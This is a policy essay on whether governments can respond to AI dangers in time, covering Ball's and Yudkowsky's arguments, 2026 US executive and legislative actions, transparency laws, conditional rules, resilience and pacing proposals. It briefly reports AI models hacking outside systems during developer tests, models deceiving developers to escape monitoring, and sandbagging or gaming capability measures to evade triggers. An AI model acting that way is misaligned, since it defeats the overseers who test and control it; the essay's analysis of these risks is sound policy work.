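AI also speeds up the capability research that creates the danger. Suppose the warning would come 36 months before the harm, just long enough to get this test ready. If AI doubles the speed of both capability research and technical safety work, the warning would come only 18 months before the harm, but the test would take 24 months because its nontechnical part would still take 12. The test would be six months late even though safety research had kept pace with capabilities. To be ready in time, the technical part would have to take six months, a quarter of its original length.

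If people had completed the 12 months of agreement in advance, the technical work would take 12 months at double speed and finish six months early. The prospect of AI speeding up research is therefore a reason to begin with the steps that depend on people, such as agreeing on what a test must show, giving an authority the legal power to require it, and training staff to judge the results. It is also a reason to postpone some technical work. If a government paid experts for 20 person-years of hand-written proofs today, AI might be able to produce them for a fraction of the price before the experts had finished.

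## Would governments act in time once danger is visible?

Long lead times would matter less if governments could catch up quickly once they saw a danger. Premise W5 of the case for waiting is that they could. Dean Ball made the fullest argument for it in 2024, while opposing California's SB 1047.

### Ball's three premises

In Hyperdimensional, Ball asked what people must believe if they think that waiting for evidence would leave too little time. He listed three things:

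1. Models will leap from doing little harm to causing catastrophes, such as $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will properly control those models.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball held that the worry depends on all three being true, which makes it look far-fetched. If each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only one in eight.

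He found the leap the easiest to believe. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target's value as well as the attacker's skill, so the first model that really helped with hacking might do a great deal of harm. But the worry holds even if models improve steadily, because lawmakers may take longer to respond than the models take to become dangerous.

Ball described four ways the second premise could come true. The first dangerous model could have open weights, a company could control its closed model badly, open-weight developers could soon copy a closed model, or a hostile group or state could build its own. He thought each was unlikely, but only one has to happen. If each independently had a 15% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 48%.

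Two of the four now look more plausible than they did in 2024. Ball expected closed developers to notice misuse and stop it, but the break-ins of 2026 happened in developers' own tests, and Anthropic took more than six months to discover one of them. He also expected companies such as Meta and Mistral to hold back open-weight models once a closed model had shown catastrophic abilities. If public models are only a few months behind the frontier, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, every developer of open-weight models would have to hold back, including those outside the United States. Ball had a good reply to his critics about hostile states, which was that these states don't care whether California's attorney general sues them, so an early state law would not have stopped them.

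To support the third premise, Ball cited the pandemic and the Defense Production Act, which he thought would let the federal government seize a company's computers, intellectual property "and even the office furniture". He conceded that the government had handled slow-moving problems such as the federal debt badly, but thought it reacted aggressively when it felt threatened.

The critics, however, need to believe only that serious harm may come before an adequate response is ready. That could happen without a leap in capabilities, and even if governments take the danger seriously. An alarmed government can still act too late or regulate the wrong thing, and the next administration can cancel what it did.

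Ball's conclusion was narrower than W5. He argued that rejecting one bill in 2024 would probably still leave lawmakers time to act later, and he said he would not be shocked if evidence of danger appeared soon.

A year later, Ball thought some of that evidence had appeared. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. New "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, had impressed him, and he now supported SB 53. In the meantime he had worked at the White House, where he helped update rules requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and the sequences they order, as a precaution against an attack that has not happened.

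He still thought government in a democracy was "sort of meant to be reactive", and he still opposed ambitious regulation. He changed his mind because of evidence, which is consistent with the view in his 2024 essay that policy should respond to evidence. His example shows that one attentive analyst can respond to a warning within about a year, but a legislature can do the same only if a majority of its members agree to act.

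### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, gave a reason to expect that majority to form late. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Among students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, someone responded in only three of eight groups. If the three had decided independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time.

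Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This is true even though most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire. He expected no such signal for artificial general intelligence. He also found little reassurance in history, because important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they appeared.

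AI has also been the subject of many false alarms. Ball recalls several "AI summers", when researchers thought general intelligence was near, and the disappointments that followed. Yudkowsky's argument explains how sensible people can collectively ignore good evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is good. Ball's argument implies that alarming capabilities will lead to prompt and useful action, while Yudkowsky's implies that officials will keep waiting for one another even as the evidence builds up.

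### California, the Senate and the states

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball noted that no public model yet qualified. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

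The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. This is good evidence for Ball's narrow claim, because California had a frontier law three months before the most alarming model of 2026 appeared. But SB 53 was weaker than its predecessor. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

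In Washington the main dispute was over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, after a compromise on a five-year moratorium had collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, but it did not add federal rules for frontier models. In December 2025 the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2025) listed only one enacted federal AI law, which covers intimate images published without consent. Congress also included provisions on military AI in its annual defence act, according to Tech Policy Press.

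President Trump then tried to achieve by executive order part of what the Senate had rejected. Lathrop GPM, another law firm, describes the December 2025 order as promoting federal preemption, in which federal policy displaces state law. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration also went to court, with the Justice Department joining a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). Much of the federal government's effort on AI in this period went into preventing regulation.

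### The White House after Mythos

The administration changed course in spring 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing such risks.

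This was close to the public alarm that Yudkowsky had not expected. Everyone at such a meeting learns that the others are worried too. But the alarm was about hacking, and it gave little indication of when other dangers would arrive.

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Trump was due to sign an order on pre-release reviews on 21 May but cancelled, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. PPC Land reports that the draft gave the government 90 days with each model and that the industry had objected. The order he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, and developers can decline to take part. It also disclaims any power to license AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

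Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Quick executive action is easy to undo, so a government that relies on it may have to start again after an election.

Ten days after the order, the administration showed that it could act quickly. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The demand included foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that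 Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

The models were unavailable for 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Rasser (2026) took the episode as proof that the government needs options between doing nothing and shutting AI down.

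The order was the kind of reaction Ball had predicted, and it was poorly targeted. It sorted users by nationality, but a model can attack outside systems during its developer's own tests, with no foreign user involved. OpenAI disclosed such an incident less than six weeks later. The reversals also left companies unsure what the government wanted. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

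Over the summer, the voluntary system began to look less voluntary. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system and asking which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

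The United States moved quickly from disclaiming licences to something resembling them, taking about four months and passing no new law. But the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it tests for the right things, and it carries at least as much risk of giving officials too much discretion as a statute would.

### Warnings from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. The people closest to the technology were now publicly warning of danger, which corresponds to people in Yudkowsky's experiment reporting the smoke.

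The government responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, one of the signatories, called it only "a start".

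The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies can still back out, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

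On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had months more warning than the government did. Ball's argument depends on officials seeing the danger when it appears, but unless developers are required to report it, officials may learn of it only when developers choose to tell them.

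### Congress and the three pending bills

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June, which combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but that its block on state laws made it harmful overall.

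Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they and others introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Progress then slowed. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus and that the president still opposed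 regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the 2025 moratorium.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
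|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

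The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican has formally backed it. It would have government evaluators test models before developers used them internally. Its emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months.

None of the three bills is law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass within weeks. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, and that should help. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers.

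### Britain and China

Legislation has been slow in Britain too. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute was testing models throughout that time, so the government had technical knowledge before it had legal powers.

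China acted much sooner. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The regulator didn't need a vote in the legislature, and it could build on existing controls over online content. The rules mainly restrict the content that public services may generate. They exempt research that developers don't offer to the public, which leaves internal deployment unregulated. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up broader AI legislation.

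### Fast orders, slow preparation

The response to the pandemic, Ball's main example of speed, was fast in some areas and slow in others. In March 2020 US states improvised restrictions, closing schools and businesses within weeks. Testing took longer because the first kits the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out in February were faulty. Governments could not have improvised a vaccine. The first was ready in under a year largely because researchers had already spent years on mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses.

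AI policy in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The Commerce Department took two models offline within hours because it already had legal authority over exports. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, which also required no new law. The pause depended on the companies' agreement, however, and their joint statement of 5 December announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause.

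The next table measures each US step from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

| Step | Date | Time after Mythos | Does it bind developers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements on access before release | 5 May 2026 | 4 weeks | No | EY |
| Executive order on 30-day reviews | 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks | No | O'Brien |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 9 weeks | Yes, but for only 18 days | Bloomberg; Rasser |
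| Testing framework finished | August 2026 | About 4 months | Officially no | CBS News |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 25 weeks | No | Basu |
| First deadlines under the accord | 31 December 2026 | 38 weeks | No | Stan |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, had Congress passed it on 4 December | June 2028 | 26 months | Yes | Hashim and colleagues |

Ball was right that the government would not be indifferent, since it took its first steps within a month. Yudkowsky's prediction fits the years before Mythos better than it fits the later steps, because by autumn officials, companies and both parties in Congress were openly worried. They did not agree, however, on what to do. Ball's period of 6 to 18 months, counted from Mythos, ends in October 2027. Congress could still pass a law within it, but a law with an 18-month delay could not take full effect by then.

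Nobody can say whether this was fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, because none has happened and the length of that warning interval is unknown. No response to Mythos could have prevented one smaller harm, the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because it happened three months before Mythos alarmed anyone. The reviews that followed cover models before public release and may miss those that a developer only tests or uses internally.

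A warning about automated research could be even harder to act on. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is an attempt to build the alarm that Yudkowsky said was missing. In November, METR tentatively found that the models had crossed it, but the finding led to no urgent meeting of chief executives.

Governments are best prepared for the weaknesses in cryptography. According to Hashim and colleagues, the NSA was able to call for "immediate" upgrades because NIST's post-quantum standards already existed. NIST had asked researchers for new methods in 2016, years before anyone knew that AI models would find flaws in the older ones, and it published its first finished standards in 2024.

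## Policies between waiting and restricting

NIST worked on new cryptography for years before anyone urgently needed it, and that work restricted nobody. Supporters of several similar proposals for AI want governments to keep learning about the technology and be able to respond quickly if it turns out to be dangerous.

Under the lead-time inequality, a response that starts at a warning must be finished before the harm would happen. A government can therefore respond faster, reduce the harm, or delay the technology that would cause it. Building capacity, requiring transparency and passing conditional rules speed up the response, either by providing earlier warning or by leaving less work to do afterwards. Resilience reduces the harm, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, delays the technology.

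### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock call their approach "radical optionality". They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet settling what the rules will be, and they start from five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, which might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance.
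3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Governments take so long to build the capacity to govern well that they may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to clear.

Someone who favours waiting could accept all of this except the last assumption. Past cases support that assumption better for legal powers than for technical staff, since Britain began testing models quickly but was slow to legislate. The assumption about benefits also matters, because a person who expected AI to do more harm than good would want restrictions now.

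Besides reporting duties and whistleblower protections, the proposal calls for governments to share information with close allies, publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, and build the capacity to test models before release, through voluntary and mandatory programmes. Legislators would write definitions that officials could update more quickly than a statute can be amended, as the European Commission did when it raised its threshold for general-purpose models without a new law.

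Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear the cost and describe the burden on companies as "negligible". That is plausible for whistleblower protection and information sharing, but mandatory testing could delay a release. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that standard, even a 30-day government review is a real burden, unless officials can run their tests at the same time as the developer.

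Some frontier AI bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that start-ups dispute whether this threshold spares them the compliance work.

Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes are so high that almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. But the same reasoning would justify the heavy restrictions they want to avoid. Their better argument is that most of their measures cost little. In the earlier worked example, a monitoring programme that cost 1 was worth having even if the danger was only about 3% likely.

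The main objection is that governments tend to use the powers they build. The Trump administration's voluntary testing programme, for example, soon came to resemble a licensing system. A legislature could reduce this risk by first building expertise and establishing a right to information, and requiring a separate vote before officials can block a model.

### What transparency laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their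 models internally, so the law covers some models that are not yet products.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Large developers that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

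These duties cost little for the companies they cover, most of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. California's largest fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The duties let officials and outside researchers compare what a developer promised with what it did, and a later legislature can base stricter rules on several years of reports instead of guesses.

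How much warning the reports give depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53 probably didn't require developers to report them. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses, and a law that requires a report only after an injury misses those lessons. California could fix this by broadening the definition.

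A disclosure law also can't stop a developer that openly reports a danger and carries on. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Amodei considered existing transparency laws insufficient. He wanted frontier models to be tested rigorously, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a smaller addition, under which developers would also publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators.

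Leicht thinks disclosure laws are worthwhile but worries that if campaigners call AI the greatest danger in history and then ask only for reports, a politician who wants to lead on the issue will have little to offer voters. California's governor vetoed the ambitious bill and signed the modest one, which shows that a modest law can pass. It doesn't show whether such a law attracts anyone willing to fight for more, which is Leicht's concern.

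People also disagree about whether a federal transparency law should replace the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan that a frontier developer published in June 2026. Congress would copy the main requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then stop states from adding their own. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule would save companies some duplicate paperwork, but if Congress defined incidents as narrowly as California did, no state could try a better definition.

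### Rules with a trigger

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, or else to hold the model back. Karnofsky recommends that developers start with rough methods and keep improving them, and these commitments are the main example of that approach.

The early versions were rough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed the full automation of "opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" as one capability to test for, but did not specify which organisations count or how often an attack must succeed. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative. Karnofsky answers that rigorous commitments were not available, so the realistic alternative was to do almost nothing until the risks were much clearer.

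A conditional rule gives the same idea legal force. Legislators agree on a duty now, but it takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Until then, it requires little of developers beyond running the tests that check for the condition. The slow bargaining over the law would therefore happen before the warning instead of after it.

Leicht says the idea "looks elegant on a whiteboard" but works badly in practice, mainly because nobody can measure capabilities well enough. If a panel of experts decides when the condition applies, developers can't predict when their duties will start. If the law names a specific test, developers can train their models to do well or badly on it. They could escape the rule by having a model deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

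The earlier example of a rule that costs 10 and a danger that would do harm worth 100 gives some idea of how good a trigger has to be. Suppose again that the danger is 20% likely, and that a rule triggered in time prevents 90% of the harm. The trigger works in 90% of the cases where the danger is real, but it also goes off in 10% of the cases where there is no danger. The expected cost is then

0.2 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 6.4,

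compared with 10 for imposing the rule at once. If sandbagging lowered the trigger's success rate from 90% to 50%, the cost would rise to 12.8 and the immediate rule would be better. The two are equal when the trigger works about two-thirds of the time. A conditional rule can thus be useful with an imperfect test, but not with one that developers can easily defeat.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic said it had met a voluntary trigger, its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company wrote the threshold, judged when it was met and chose how to respond. Under a law, someone else would have to make at least some of those decisions, and developers could challenge them in court.

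Leicht's other objection is that politicians get no credit for conditional rules. They want to show voters that they have dealt with a worry, and a conditional rule might not take effect for years, if ever. He thinks such rules suit subjects the public ignores, and AI is no longer one of them. Legislators could address this by combining a conditional limit with reporting duties that start immediately. They would then have something to show voters, and the reports would help officials judge when the condition was met.

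### Strengthening defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, partly by arguing against nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can have powerful AI. The world has limited the spread of nuclear weapons with a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was possible at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are public and rivals can match a frontier model within months.

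Some argue that to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, require licenses for releases, and then tighten the rules as models improved. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they argue, the priority should be to prepare for when everyone has those capabilities.

They also point to earlier restrictions that now look mistaken. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first version of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The US government also limited exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the technology. As an example on the other side, they acknowledge that the public accepted more government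 surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

For cybersecurity, they propose using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying outside experts for finding flaws, and not only in technology companies' products. For biology, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous with AI's help so that others can fix the gaps they find. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

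Securing computer systems is expensive, though AI companies would pay little of the cost. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If a rich company with many software engineers had that many, a hospital or a town council will need a lot of outside help.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected this work and call the policy response so far "underwhelming". Resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, and they think decades of added procedures and veto points have made the US federal government bad at providing both. Giving an order to one company is much simpler. This is awkward for their argument because the policy they prefer also has a long lead time. If a government rejected restrictions in favor of resilience and then didn't fund it, it would have neither policy in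 place.

Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. A hospital can patch its computers and a laboratory can check its customers, but it is hard to say what a society should strengthen against a highly capable AI that its developer no longer controls. For most other dangers, people with very different views of regulation agree on resilience. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for governments has two parts, public investment in resilience and binding duties for developers (Anthropic, 2026).

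### Slowing the frontier

All these policies take the speed of AI development as given, but pacing would change it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, whether in one country or worldwide. Amodei supports pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up.

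The time that pacing gains depends on when it happens. Suppose a warning comes 12 months before a harm, and the safety test that would prevent the harm takes 18 months to develop, starting from the warning. If developers work at half speed after the warning, the harm comes after 24 months instead of 12, and the test is ready six months before it. If they instead stop for six weeks before the warning, the warning and the harm both come six weeks later, still 12 months apart, so the stop helps only with work that is already under way.

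In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht distinguishes pacing from a pause, in which development halts and later resumes, perhaps in worse circumstances. Under pacing, society would develop AI faster when its defences were good and slower when they weren't. But he complains that nobody has said precisely how this would work. He expects governments to attempt it before long, and thinks they will adopt a flawed version unless people develop better ones now.

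Amodei offered a more detailed version at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes legislation with five elements, which Parekh describes in some detail:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
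- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors do.
- A new frontier model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve later models.
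- A qualified agency would stop developers from passing set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period, the newest idea, is supposed to prevent a loop in which each model immediately starts work on its successor. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

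At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. The wait would slow progress by less than these amounts, since researchers could keep using the previous model. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a similar rule lowered the risk of catastrophe far less than reserving computing power for safety research and customers did.

How developers use the time therefore matters more than the wait itself. Anthropic has taken some useful steps. According to Constantin, it moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. These decisions weaken its position in a close race, but it can reverse them whenever it likes.

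### A yardstick for limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day that Amodei published his proposal. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would agree on shared limits, and each would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit but has no regulator. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

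They do suggest a yardstick. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower score is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number instead, and call it the pretraining loss.

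Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, and it remains informative after models have mastered the usual benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has improved alongside advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Because perplexity is a definite number, a rule based on it would avoid the vagueness that Leicht dislikes in conditional rules.

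Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes it and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks in the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out these drawbacks.

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't account for improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Some limits on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

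Developers could also easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

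Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but others have reached similar conclusions. Pachocki himself said the proposal's difficulties include advances outside pretraining and comparing scores from different companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also call the measure gameable. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though it would predict ordinary text badly. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity, but think other forms of pacing would work better.

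Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure, as METR found when it examined the speedup of AI research at Anthropic. A regulator would probably need several measures at once, because manipulating all of them would be harder for a developer than raising its model's loss.

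### Who would set the pace

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). There are some grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026) had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Parekh thinks Amodei's testing rules and capability thresholds would together amount almost to a licence to train, which is the kind of power companies have most to gain from capturing.

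The plan's capability thresholds are more open to regulatory capture than a fixed waiting period, because someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A fixed waiting period leaves officials little discretion. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, it would delay the leader and not the companies behind it. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions about safeguards, but the regulated companies would lobby over how to define that process.

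Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself, and the two plans differ on this. Amodei wants Congress and a public agency to enforce the limits, while Altman and Brockman describe an agreement among developers. An agreement would be quicker to make but easier to abandon, and it would need the exemption from competition law that Amodei asked for in September. It would also let the companies with the most to gain from going faster set the pace.

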